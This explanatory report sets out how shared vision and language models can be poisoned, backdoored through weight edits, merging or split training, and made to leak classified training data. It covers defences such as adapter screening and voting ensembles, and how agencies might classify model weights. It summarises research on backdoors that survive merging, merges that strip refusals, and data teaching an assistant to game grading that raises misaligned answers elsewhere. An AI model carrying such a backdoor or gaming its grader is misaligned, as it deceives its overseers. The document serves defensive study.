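Suppose 200 of the 20,000 images Team A submits are poisoned. The risk may depend on how the agency trains version 2. The poisoned images make up 1 per cent of the training data if the agency fine-tunes version 1 on Team A's images alone, but only about 0.02 per cent if it retrains on the full collection of 1,020,000 images. The table compares both cases with the published results.

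| Published result | Retraining on all 1,020,000 images | Fine-tuning on Team A's 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: 250 documents | 200 is slightly too few | 200 is slightly too few |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: at least 750 examples | 200 is too few | 200 is too few |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*: 23 examples on the smaller model | 200 is more than enough | 200 is more than enough |
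| *CIS-BA*: full strength at about 0.9 per cent | The attacker would need about 9,180 | The attacker would need about 180 |

Three of these results come from language models, and the fourth did not use satellite images, so they do not show whether 200 images would be enough to corrupt this detector. The agency should not be reassured that 200 images are only 0.02 per cent of the collection, though, because backdoors worked at far smaller shares in the language-model experiments. It also has a practical reason to check each submission before mixing it in. A reviewer who picks 100 images at random from Team A's batch has a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones, against about 2 per cent when picking from the full collection, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it as bad.

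Team B could do more harm than Team A because it labels every fuel tanker in the collection. It could falsely label every tanker that shares some visible feature, leaving no large group of correctly labelled tankers with that feature to offset the false labels.

### Changing the weights or the code

Someone with permission to write to the model file can corrupt the model without touching its training data. In a language model, some of the middle layers act rather like a lookup table, in which one set of weights recognises a subject and the next supplies facts about it. An attacker can calculate a small change to the weights that replaces the answer for one entry and leaves nearly all the others alone. Reese and colleagues describe such an attack that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, it often succeeded nearly every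 time and barely reduced normal performance. Later work used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of a particular word.

Image models can be corrupted in the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a set of slides for a US Department of Energy conference, describes an edit that Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir made to a face-recognition model. The edited model was 99.35 per cent accurate overall, but it mistook new pictures of one actor for another specific actor 91.51 per cent of the time. An edit like this adds no bad images or labels to the training data, so searching that data will not reveal it.

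A contributor can also hide a behaviour in the architecture, the plan that sets which calculations a model performs and in what order. For example, they could alter one of the standard components that pass signals between layers so that it reacts to a particular input. TrojAI left this method out of its experiments on the grounds that a buyer can compare the plan with well-known published designs. This is reasonable for standard models, but a unit that has designed its own model has no published version to compare it with.

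Training code may give one person the widest reach, because it processes every team's data. It can change labels as it loads them, count some examples more heavily than others or adjust the weights directly, all without changing the stored images and labels. It can also make poisoned data much more effective. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, showed that with tampered training software, a single poisoned image could be enough for a success rate above 97 per cent on standard image collections. They put the usual requirement at 5 to 10 per cent of the data. In the four-team example, Team C has this access, and even an honest mistake in its code would affect everyone. If the code shrinks the pictures too far, for instance, small vehicles become unrecognisable.

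### Model files that run code

Some model files run code when they are loaded, so they can do harm before the model processes any input. According to the allied guidance from NCSC New Zealand, an attacker can add malicious code during serialisation, the step that packages a model's weights and settings into a file. The attacker can also put the code in a script that runs after installation or in the code that prepares inputs for the model.

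The guidance also describes malware split into pieces among a model's weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan. Another program, or the loading process, can reassemble the pieces and run them. The model may still perform as expected, so accuracy tests would not reveal the malware.

Such an attack could do more damage than a bad batch of labels, because the code typically runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. If that person is an engineer with access to the training data and the model catalogue, the attacker may be able to copy or alter everything the engineer can reach, including unrelated models. Safer file formats store only numbers.

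### Honest mistakes and natural trojans

Many faults that look like sabotage are accidents. The allied guidance treats inaccurate or unrepresentative data as a separate risk from poisoning. The distinction matters for discipline and criminal investigations but not for training, because a false label adds the same amount to the loss whether the person who wrote it was hostile, tired or badly instructed.

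An honest labelling mistake can have a similar effect to Kegelmeyer's attack, which mislabelled clusters of similar objects. A labelling contractor who misunderstands one instruction will make the same mistake on every similar object. Occasional slips scattered over the whole collection do less harm, because correct labels on similar images outweigh them. When a model consistently misclassified one kind of input, Reese and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether the model contained a trojan or was just badly trained.

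Duplicated data is another common accident. Training adds up the loss for every copy, so an image that appears 50 times counts 50 times as much as an image that appears once. A wrong label on that image gets the same extra weight, although 50 copies of one picture teach the model less about other pictures than 50 different examples would. Drone video can introduce near-duplicates without anyone copying a file, because frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. If some of those frames are in the training set and others are in the test set, the model can score well by memorizing the scene.

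Models also learn shortcuts from backgrounds. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. TrojAI found that clean models often develop such weaknesses, which can behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans.

One of their tests resembles the work of an intelligence agency. They fine-tuned an image model on a public collection of more than a million satellite pictures sorted into about 60 categories, including airports, hospitals and military facilities. The model named the right category 67 per cent of the time. The team then checked whether its errors depended on factors that should not matter, such as cloud cover, time of day or region.

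Two of these factors mattered a great deal for military facilities. Error rates for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from those at other times by about 14 standard errors (a measure of how much difference chance alone would produce). The model also made markedly fewer errors between 30 and 60 degrees east, which includes most of the Middle East, than at other longitudes. It may have learned what bases look like in that region, or what the region itself looks like.

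The team called the analysis exploratory. They tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect, though probably not enough to explain a gap this large. They also assumed that time and place were independent, but many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time. If the recorded hours follow a single world clock, the hour partly reveals the location, and the two findings may be the same finding.

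Ordinary testing can miss a natural trojan for the same reason it misses a planted one. If the test pictures come from the same regions and times of day as the training pictures, the shortcut works on both. An adversary who discovered the weakness could exploit it without access to the agency's data or code, for example by building a facility in surroundings where the model performs badly.

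## What goes wrong when separate changes are combined?

In the four-team example, each team tested only its own change. Each of the four changes can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The teams know how version 1 performs on its own and with each single change, so 11 combinations are untested, including the one the operators use. With ten changes, 1,013 combinations would be untested. Nobody can try them all, so approval usually rests on the assumption that changes which are harmless alone stay harmless together.

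### Ordinary faults

Different labelling rules can spoil a model even if every labeller follows instructions. Suppose one team marks any pick-up truck with a gun mount as military, while another calls it civilian until somebody fits the gun. The combined collection then holds near-identical trucks with opposite labels. If a share *s* of those labels are "military", and the model gives such trucks a confidence *p* of being military, a common loss for this kind of task averages

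loss = −*s* × log(*p*) − (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*)

The training loss is lowest when the model's confidence, *p*, equals *s*, the share of labels that are "military". If six labels in ten are "military", training pushes the model towards a confidence of 0.6 for every truck of this kind. If an administrator then sets the display threshold at 0.7, none of these trucks appear on the analysts' screens. Neither team would have seen this in its own tests, because each wrote its test labels by its own rules.

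If the two teams' images also look different, for example because one team's all come from a new sensor, the model can lower its loss by applying that team's rule to new-sensor images and the other team's rule to the rest. It then puts the same truck in different categories depending on which sensor photographed it.

Fine-tuning can also undo earlier training. The loss covers only the examples in the current run, so a change to the weights that slightly improves performance on desert images counts as progress even if it ruins performance on farmland. Safeguards can disappear the same way. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion weights on conversations about finance. Even without an attack, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies to about 20 per cent of harmful requests. They suspected that the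 fine-tuning itself was the cause, but they gave no figure for the model beforehand, so it is unclear how much the rate rose.

Merging models can make their earlier test results out of date. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, merged six image models that had each been good at one task. Accuracy fell from 98 to 62 per cent on satellite pictures of land use and from 94 to 43 per cent on traffic signs. The average over the six tasks fell from 83 to 64 per cent. One of the six models carried a backdoor, so merging alone may not explain these losses. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, merged three language models without backdoors, each with 8 billion weights. With the simplest merging method, the loss was between 1 and 5 percentage points per task. The loss evidently varies a lot, and an agency can measure it only by testing the merged model.

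### Clean data that makes poison work

In the poisoning experiments described earlier, clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, or helped to hide it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make the poison take effect. The title refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion weights. The team told one copy, the teacher, to answer everything in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A filter kept only replies that were plain lists of whole numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. The original model, without this instruction, wrote the clean examples, which were number lists for users with other names or no name. The team then trained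 a third copy, the student, on these lists and asked it everyday questions. Earlier research had shown that a student can pick up a teacher's habits from unrelated output if both start from the same weights.

A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. With 100,000 clean lists added, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0 to 98.7 per cent.

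Longer training does not explain the effect, because a student trained on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture required, still produced no German. A simple shortage of poisoned lists does not explain it either, since training on twenty times as many without clean ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. When the team held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, the rate was zero with all clean data, 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent poisoned, and zero with all poisoned data.

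In the most informative control, the team removed the triggers by deleting the names from every example, clean and poisoned, in nine versions of the experiment. The student stopped producing German in all nine, although the rate had exceeded 90 per cent in some of them with the names in place. The student therefore needed some feature that distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

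Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other settings:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird with names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. The clean examples gave other users names from the same book that are still current. The team measured how often the model then answered general questions in the manner of a nineteenth-century person.
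- **Cheating on tests.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that asked for this. The clean examples were honest answers under a normal prompt. The team measured how often the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions.
- **Handwritten digits.** A small image classifier trained on digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The clean examples were the same kinds of digit with no patch and the right label. The team tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which it had never poisoned.

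| Setting | Trigger present, trained on poison alone | Trigger present, clean data mixed in | Trigger absent, clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B. The increase in misaligned answers is the smallest of the four but the most worrying, because the harmful behaviour appeared nowhere in the training examples. The digit experiment is the closest to a vehicle detector, but the patch already fooled the classifier on digits from 0 to 4 without any clean data. The clean data spread the fault to digits that nobody had poisoned.

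The effect depended on the clean examples resembling the poisoned ones. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German rate fell to zero. Replacing half of them weakened the effect but did not remove it. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones.

### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example offers two possible reasons for the German habit, namely the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *t* be the part of the habit that training attaches to the task and *g* the part it attaches to the trigger. Training picks the values that make this total smallest:

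total = *n*ₚ × (1 − *t* − *g*)² + (*a* + *q* × *n*꜀) × *t*² + *c* × *g*²

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The first term penalises a failure to reproduce the habit on poisoned examples. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly the model resists attaching anything to the task or to the trigger. The team assumes that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task makes up most of each example while the trigger is a single word. Setting both slopes to zero and solving gives

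*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Everyday questions that mention Michael contain the trigger but not the number task, so only *g* affects the answers. With the team's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *g* rises from 0.03 with no clean data to 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. When there are only poisoned examples, the easiest solution is to link the habit to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the habit, so training links the habit to the trigger instead.

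The formula predicts the general shape correctly but gets some details wrong. For a fixed total of closely matching examples, it predicts a peak when about half are poisoned, but the main experiment peaked at 30 per cent. It also cannot explain why Gemma learned the habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The team calls it a simplified hypothesis, which seems fair.

### One team's poison and another team's clean data

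Suppose Team A's batch contains poisoned data, and all of its images carry a visible mark from their sensor, such as a thin border. A reviewer fine-tunes a copy of version 1 on the batch, sees no harm and approves the batch. Team B then supplies unpoisoned images of the same kinds of vehicle without the border. A model trained on both batches could learn a rule about the border that it would not have learned from either one alone.

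Retraining the model without one team's contribution, the obvious way to trace a fault, would not show which team was responsible, because the fault goes away whether an engineer leaves out Team A's images or Team B's. Possibly neither team is to blame, since the effect needs only an unwanted behaviour in one source and some feature that identifies that source. Clarke and colleagues point out that it could arise when engineers train one model on the outputs of several specialist models, with each specialist's subject serving as the trigger.

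Reviewers should still check each batch before mixing it in, but a trial run on the batch alone is weak evidence of safety. A better trial would include the data the batch will join. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies the source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data, but they have not tested this. It would be difficult for imagery, because each sensor affects how all its pictures look.

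The experiments used two fairly small language models and one very small classifier, all with purpose-built data. Nearly all the language-model runs trained adapters. When the team trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the German usually appeared and then faded in later passes through the data. With a simpler training method than the usual one, it never appeared. Nobody has yet shown the effect in an object detector, so it is a reason to test combinations, but the risk to Maven or any similar system has not been measured.

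### Adding the teams' weights together

Teams can also combine their work after training, by merging weights. In the simplest method, engineers take each team's change from a common starting model, scale it and add up the results:

merged weights = base weights + *λ*₁ × (Team 1's weights − base weights) + *λ*₂ × (Team 2's weights − base weights) + …

The multiplier *λ* sets how much each team's change counts. For example, if a weight is 0.80 in the base model, 0.90 in Team 1's version and 0.76 in Team 2's, and both multipliers are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.83. More elaborate methods drop small changes, or resolve cases where teams moved a weight in opposite directions, before adding the changes.

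Averaging two safe models can produce an unsafe one, because a model's behaviour depends on all its weights together. Averaging is still cautious for some purposes, since it reduces the size of each change. If ten teams contribute equally, each team's change shrinks to a tenth of its size.

### Backdoors that survive merging

Dilution defeats crude attacks. Yuan and colleagues found that a simple backdoor that worked every time in one contributor's language model never worked after that model was merged with two honest ones. They then designed a backdoor to survive merging. Their attacker supplies one model and knows the public base model, but not what the other contributors' models do or how the victim will merge them.

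That attacker succeeded on more than 90 per cent of inputs containing the trigger, across three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights and four merging methods. The backdoor also worked on tasks the attacker had never seen. In the default test, the merged model lost 3.4 percentage points on the attacker's own task and at most one point on the other tasks, too little to arouse much suspicion. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent with six merged models instead of three, and was still high when the attacker's model had a weight of only 0.2.

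Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, made the odds worse for the attacker by merging one backdoored image model with nine honest ones trained for the same task. They tried three attacks on two image collections:

| Attack | Success on first collection | Success on second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patch tailored to the base model | 27% | 84% |
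| Strengthened version of the tailored attack | 97% | Almost 100% |

With the tailored patch, accuracy on normal images stayed within 0.1 percentage points of a clean merge in all single-attack and strongest-attack runs. Outnumbering a malicious contributor nine to one therefore does not by itself protect the merged model.

The tailored patch works so well because it exploits a weakness in the base model, and every model built on that base inherits the weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of the same kind of attack, the trigger fooled a car-recognition model 79 per cent of the time before any merging, although the attacker had supplied only the model for a different task. When agencies build on public models, outsiders can study those weaknesses for as long as they like.

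Removing a contribution may not help either. Engineers sometimes run the merging formula in reverse, subtracting a team's change to remove a skill. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, designed a contribution with two backdoors, one that works when the victim adds the change and another when the victim subtracts it. They report nearly perfect success on image models and on language models of up to 14 billion weights. An agency that wants to reverse a contribution is safer restoring weights saved before it arrived.

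An attacker may not need a whole model. Some organisations train a large model by giving each participant a few consecutive layers and passing intermediate results from one participant to the next. In Ersoy and colleagues' attack, the malicious participant held one of four sections of a 1-billion-weight model and never saw a prompt or an answer in readable form. When the prompt contained the backdoor's trigger, the finished model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests. After further safety training the figure was still about 60 per cent, so later fine-tuning is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

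### Safe apart, unsafe together

In the attacks by Yuan's and Pawlak's teams, one bad contribution contained the whole backdoor. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack split across two language models. The attacker alters each model so that it still refuses harmful requests on its own, but the two alterations added together remove the refusals. The merged model then answers harmful requests without needing a trigger.

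They tested three families of model with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model family | Two originals | Originals merged | Two altered models | Altered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3% and 8% | 2% | 26% and 29% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 1% and 2% | 3% | 23% and 3% | 81% |
| Mistral | 25% and 22% | 24% | 23% and 26% | 85% |

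The merged results are alarming, but the claim that the separate models look safe is only partly true. Three of the six altered models answered at least 20 percentage points more harmful requests than their originals. The two Mistral models appeared normal on safety, but their scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 64 per cent to 48 and 50 per cent. The best-disguised altered model was one of the Llama 3 models, which answered only one percentage point more harmful requests than its original and lost about five points on the knowledge test. A reviewer who could compare the models with their originals would notice most of these changes, but one who received only the fine-tuned models might attribute a mediocre score to ordinary fine-tuning.

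The attack also requires one attacker to supply both components and the victim to merge them with each other at roughly equal weight. With Mistral, the success rate fell from 85 to 47 per cent when one model received nine-tenths of the weight. In an agency, the attacker would have to be a supplier who serves two teams, or someone with write access to both teams' models. Li and colleagues also tried a merging method that is supposed to preserve safety. It avoided the harm by putting almost all the weight on one component, so it barely combined the two. Testing the merged model for refusals would reveal this misbehaviour at once, because it is not hidden behind a trigger.

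### Screening each adapter

One defence is to test each contribution before accepting it. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a setup in which 16 organisations, over 24 rounds, each train an adapter on private data, exchange adapters with three neighbours and average what they receive. One of the 16 is malicious, and its backdoor makes a language model refuse any request containing a secret word. An adversary could use this to stop the model from helping with a chosen subject.

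Without a defence, the attack spread to honest participants who had never trained on a poisoned example. The attacker's direct neighbours ended up refusing 48 to 63 per cent of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and data, and the worst-affected participant reached 78 per cent. That participant's refusal rate barely rose for the first 12 rounds and then climbed steeply, so testing that stopped at the halfway point would have missed the attack.

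The team's defence, CHORUS, runs two tests on each incoming adapter. The first shows the model an example in which a request containing an odd word is refused, then sends a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even when the odd word is not the attacker's. The second test looks for refusal sentences that the adapter has memorised. Including a sentence in the prompt normally makes a model much more likely to produce it, but barely changes the odds if the adapter has already memorised it. Participants who received the same adapter combine their evidence, and the majority's scores decide the first test.

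The first test alone caught 90 per cent of the malicious adapters, the second alone caught 92 per cent, and together they caught all of them. The refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2 per cent or less, close to what an ideal defender who knew the attacker's identity would achieve. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters, while a competing method rejected over a third.

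CHORUS made each run take three to four times as long. It also requires an honest majority among every participant's neighbours, and it was tested only on backdoors that cause refusals. Both tests look for refusals in text, so they would not transfer directly to an image detector whose backdoor makes it overlook a vehicle. The idea might still work if each team tried a new adapter on its own images and compared the detections with those of its own model.

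### Removing suspect directions

Other defences work on the weights. A defender can try to subtract the change that added the backdoor, but doesn't know what that change looks like. Pawlak and colleagues therefore built a harmless backdoor and subtracted that instead, hoping that different backdoors alter the weights in similar ways. This reduced the tailored patch's success rate from 84 to about 65 per cent on one collection and from 27 to about 17 per cent at best on the other. It had little effect on their strengthened attack, which still succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time.

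Zhu and colleagues tested the same subtraction on their merge of six image models. The backdoor's success rate fell from 98 to 64 per cent, but average accuracy also fell, from 64 to 43 per cent, presumably because the weights that carry the backdoor also contribute to the model's normal tasks. Their own method uses 10,000 general images to train an extra model to resist disturbances like those a trigger causes, then merges it with the suspect model. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.5 per cent and left accuracy at 59 per cent. When they redesigned the attack to get around the defence, the success rate rose only to 2.4 per cent.

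Those are good results, but they are for image classifiers. The defence also lowers accuracy by about five percentage points, whether or not there was a backdoor, on top of the 20 points lost in the merge. An agency with the resources to keep six separate models may do better not to merge them.

### One model per team, and a vote

Keeping the models separate also makes a mathematical guarantee possible. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method called Deep Partition Aggregation, in which engineers divide the training data into non-overlapping parts, train one model on each part and take the majority's answer. A poisoned example can then affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

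Suppose nine teams each train their own model, and on one image seven models vote "tank" and two vote "bus". Each time an attacker corrupts a model so that its vote switches from "tank" to "bus", the gap of five shrinks by two. "Tank" still wins 5 to 4 after two models are corrupted, but "bus" wins 5 to 4 after three.

In general, corrupting *r* models cannot change the winner of a vote as long as 2 × *r* is smaller than the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Operators see the votes only after any corruption has happened, but they can apply the same rule to those votes. If the screen shows 7 to 2 for "tank" and at most two models are corrupt, uncorrupted versions of the same models would have given "tank" at least five votes.

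| Vote among nine models | Corrupted models that cannot change the answer |
|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 3 |
| 7 to 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 1 |
| 5 to 4 | 0 |

The guarantee therefore applies to one image at a time, and it is weakest on difficult images where the models disagree. It also ensures only that an attack leaves the answer unchanged, so a vote that was wrong without the attack stays wrong. Researchers report the share of test items on which the vote is both correct and provably safe. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improved that share for image classifiers against an attacker who may add, delete or alter training images.

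Voting can work better in practice than the guarantee implies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test with 20 copies of a language model of 1 billion weights, each trained on a separate part of the data and voting on every token. The attacker had altered 10 per cent of all the examples to get a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, into the model's answers. The attack succeeded 9 to 36 per cent of the time against a single model trained on all the data, depending on the subject, and less than 2 per cent of the time against the 20 voting copies. With a setting that makes answers more random, the rates were 16 to 47 per cent for the single model and below 3 per cent for the voting copies.

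Running nine models takes about nine times as much computing per image as running one, and nine times the storage. Training need not take much more computing, because each model trains on only a ninth of the data, but this also reduces accuracy. If the four-team collection of 1,020,000 images were split evenly, each model would learn from about 113,000. The models would probably still recognise common trucks, but each would have only about ten images of a launcher that appears in 90.

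The guarantee depends on the number of corrupted models, so it holds only if each contributor can affect just one, and that depends on how the agency divides its data. If the agency scatters Team A's 200 poisoned images at random, each of the nine models receives about 22 of them and all nine may be corrupted. If it divides the data by team, all 200 go to one model. Dividing by team also prevents one team's clean images from activating another team's poison, because no model is trained on both.

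Many contributors' work affects more than one of these divisions. Team B relabels fuel tankers throughout the collection, and Team C's code prepares every image, so either could corrupt all nine models. A labelling company that serves several teams can influence several votes. If all nine models start from the same public base, a trigger tailored to that base may fool most of them, however carefully the agency has separated the data.

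Voting by team has a further drawback for intelligence work, where one team often knows something that the others do not. If only Team D has pictures of a new launcher, its model may be the only one that recognises it. That model would be outvoted 8 to 1, because the rule that protects against a single saboteur rejects any detection made by only one team's model. An agency could show analysts these minority detections separately, marked as unconfirmed, but the guarantee would not cover them.

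## What secrets can leak out of the model, and what limits the leak?

When Team D's model recognises a launcher that the other models miss, anyone who sees the detection can infer that the agency has pictures of that launcher. If the pictures belong to a compartment, the detection reveals part of the secret outside it without anyone opening a file. Attackers can sometimes learn much more from a model, including individual records, and the risk grows when people with different clearances use the same weights.

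### How a model retains its training data

A model keeps traces of its training images in its weights, rather than storing the images as files. It does so because training lowers the loss on every example, and for some examples the easiest way to do that is to memorise them. A common truck appears in thousands of images, so a general rule about trucks lowers the loss on all of them. When a launcher appears in only ten images, there is little to generalise from, and training tends to fit the weights to details of those ten. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attacks on models can assist one another, reports that models memorise more about rare records than about common ones, and that several kinds of attack work better on the rare records, which in an intelligence collection are often the most secret.

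In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. A common method is to train imitations of the model, called shadow models, on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the real model's.

Duddu and colleagues ran this attack with 64 shadow models against classifiers of small colour photographs. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from the training data and 1,000 others, and allowed 10 false alarms. It found about 15 of the 1,000 training photographs in one collection and 25 in another, where guessing would have found 10. The attack is weak on average, but it may work much better on unusual records. Even a weak attack could be enough to identify a human source. Suppose a foreign security service gives slightly different versions of a document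 to five officials it suspects. If the service can tell which version an agency's language model was trained on, it knows which official passed the document on.

Data extraction means getting a model to output its training records. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word. One of their prompts asked it to repeat a single word endlessly, and it eventually began to output memorised text instead. If a model had trained on agents' reports, the same approach might produce names, meeting places or phrases that only one person could have written.

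Model inversion means reconstructing an input, or a typical input of some category, from a model's outputs or weights. In the simplest version, the attacker starts with random pixels and keeps adjusting them to raise the model's confidence that the picture shows, say, a certain radar. A stronger version uses the slopes that training computes. Suppose a computing unit multiplies each pixel *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and then adds a constant *b*. For a single image,

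slope for *w* = *e* × *x*

slope for *b* = *e*

where *e* is how fast the loss rises with the unit's output. Dividing the first slope by the second gives the pixel. If the slopes are 0.4 and 0.5, the pixel is 0.8, and repeating the division for every weight gives the whole image. Slopes averaged over many images blend the pictures together, so real reconstructions are less exact. Attackers can get at slopes when organisations train a model jointly by exchanging updates instead of data.

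A reconstructed image could reveal details of the sensor as well as the scene, through its resolution, viewing angle or characteristic noise. *Securing Sensitive AI*, an article by the vendor Everforth ECS, also lists hidden sensor characteristics among the things an adversary could find by analysing a model's weights.

In distribution inference, the attacker tries to learn about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the images came from one region, which would show an agency's collection priorities. Duddu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if one sex made up 45 or 55 per cent of the faces a model had trained on. With ordinary shadow models, the attacker was right 70 per cent of the time on a collection of celebrity photographs, and 55 per cent of the time when the shares were 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. The attacker has to start with two specific guesses to compare,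 and these are easier to make about the balance of the sexes than about an agency's list of targets.

All of Duddu and colleagues' tests used faces or small everyday photographs, and their attackers had data from the same collection as the target model. A foreign service would probably do worse than these attackers because it seldom has thousands of images from a secret American sensor, though an analyst in the same agency may well have them.

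### One team's secrets and another team's users

A shared model can undo need-to-know restrictions without any attack. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI systems. Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst, who should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If the analyst's AI assistant had trained on everything the agency holds, the analyst could ask it for the names of agents in Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the problem a Catch-22, because a model given enough data also holds too much.

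The leak is less obvious in an image model, which outputs labels and boxes rather than the text of a report. But if the agency merges Team D's adapter into the common weights, every user's detector becomes better at finding whatever Team D had pictures of. A new category in the detector's list of labels would reveal even more. Users could also notice where the detector works unusually well, as Reese and colleagues' satellite model did on military facilities around the Middle East. If a model was trained on secret imagery, unusually good performance in one region could hint that the agency collects most there.

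Filters on a model's output catch only some leaks. A filter can block a sentence that matches a classified report, but the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school explains that a language model may base its answers on classified training data even when it doesn't recite the data. For example, an assistant that advises against a certain route every Tuesday may be drawing on a classified report about Tuesday ambushes.

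Combining unclassified data can also reveal secrets. Each of 500 images of a coastline might be unclassified, but a list of when and where the satellite took them could reveal its schedule, and therefore the hours when nobody is watching. DoD wants data owners, engineers and classification officials to discuss this risk together, and for a shared model they would need to do so again whenever a team adds data.

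### How should an agency classify weights?

The main public US documents do not specify how to classify a model's weights. ISOO (2026), the office that sets US government standards for handling classified information, issued a notice on AI on 30 March. The notice bars staff from entering classified information into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to any environment that is not accredited for that information. It also advises agencies to involve their classification staff when deciding what a system may hold.

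ISOO distinguishes open systems, which may adjust their internal values in response to what users enter, from closed systems, which stay the same until developers change them. A detector that engineers retrain every month on analysts' corrections is closed on any given day, but over a year its weights come to reflect what its users enter. The definitions cover how a system behaves but not what classification level its weights should carry.

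DoD's guide deliberately leaves out differences in classification, except to require that systems handling compartmented intelligence follow existing policies. The guide recommends that system owners review a system's outputs at least every time they renew its authorisation, and consider whether the system belongs in a different security category. The authorising official decides whether to change the category. The category determines which security controls the system needs, and is separate from the Secret or Top Secret marking on the weights.

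Older rules offer some guidance by analogy. A State Department regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 9.6*, defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. A language model that can recite a secret report surely fits that definition. It is less clear whether a detector fits it if one secret image among a million has slightly changed its weights. Federal regulations for contractors, published on eCFR, require an email to carry the highest classification level in its attachment. Everforth ECS applies the same principle to models and asserts that they inherit the classification of their training data. This is a company's opinion rather than a rule, but following it is the cautious choice.

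If a model's weights are always classified at the highest level of any data used to train them, one Top Secret image among 1,020,000 would make the vehicle detector unavailable to every user with only a Secret clearance. To justify a lower marking, someone would have to show that nobody can recover the more highly classified data from the weights. Testers can try known attacks, but even if those fail, others might work. And if the combined data reveal more than any single record, even the highest level in the collection may be too low.

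### Companies training models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, models such as Claude were already answering questions in classified settings, but training models on the data would be new and would bring its own security risks. If a model is only given a report as input, its weights don't change, so the agency can remove the report by deleting the file and any temporary copies.

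The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan in which the companies would train a copy of each model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, only company staff with clearances could get access, and tests on unclassified data would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the military models would be separate versions, which should keep secrets out of the companies' public products. This separation would not keep one military user's secrets from another. The trained weights also carry traces of the data, so the Pentagon would need to control every copy of the weights as well as own the data.

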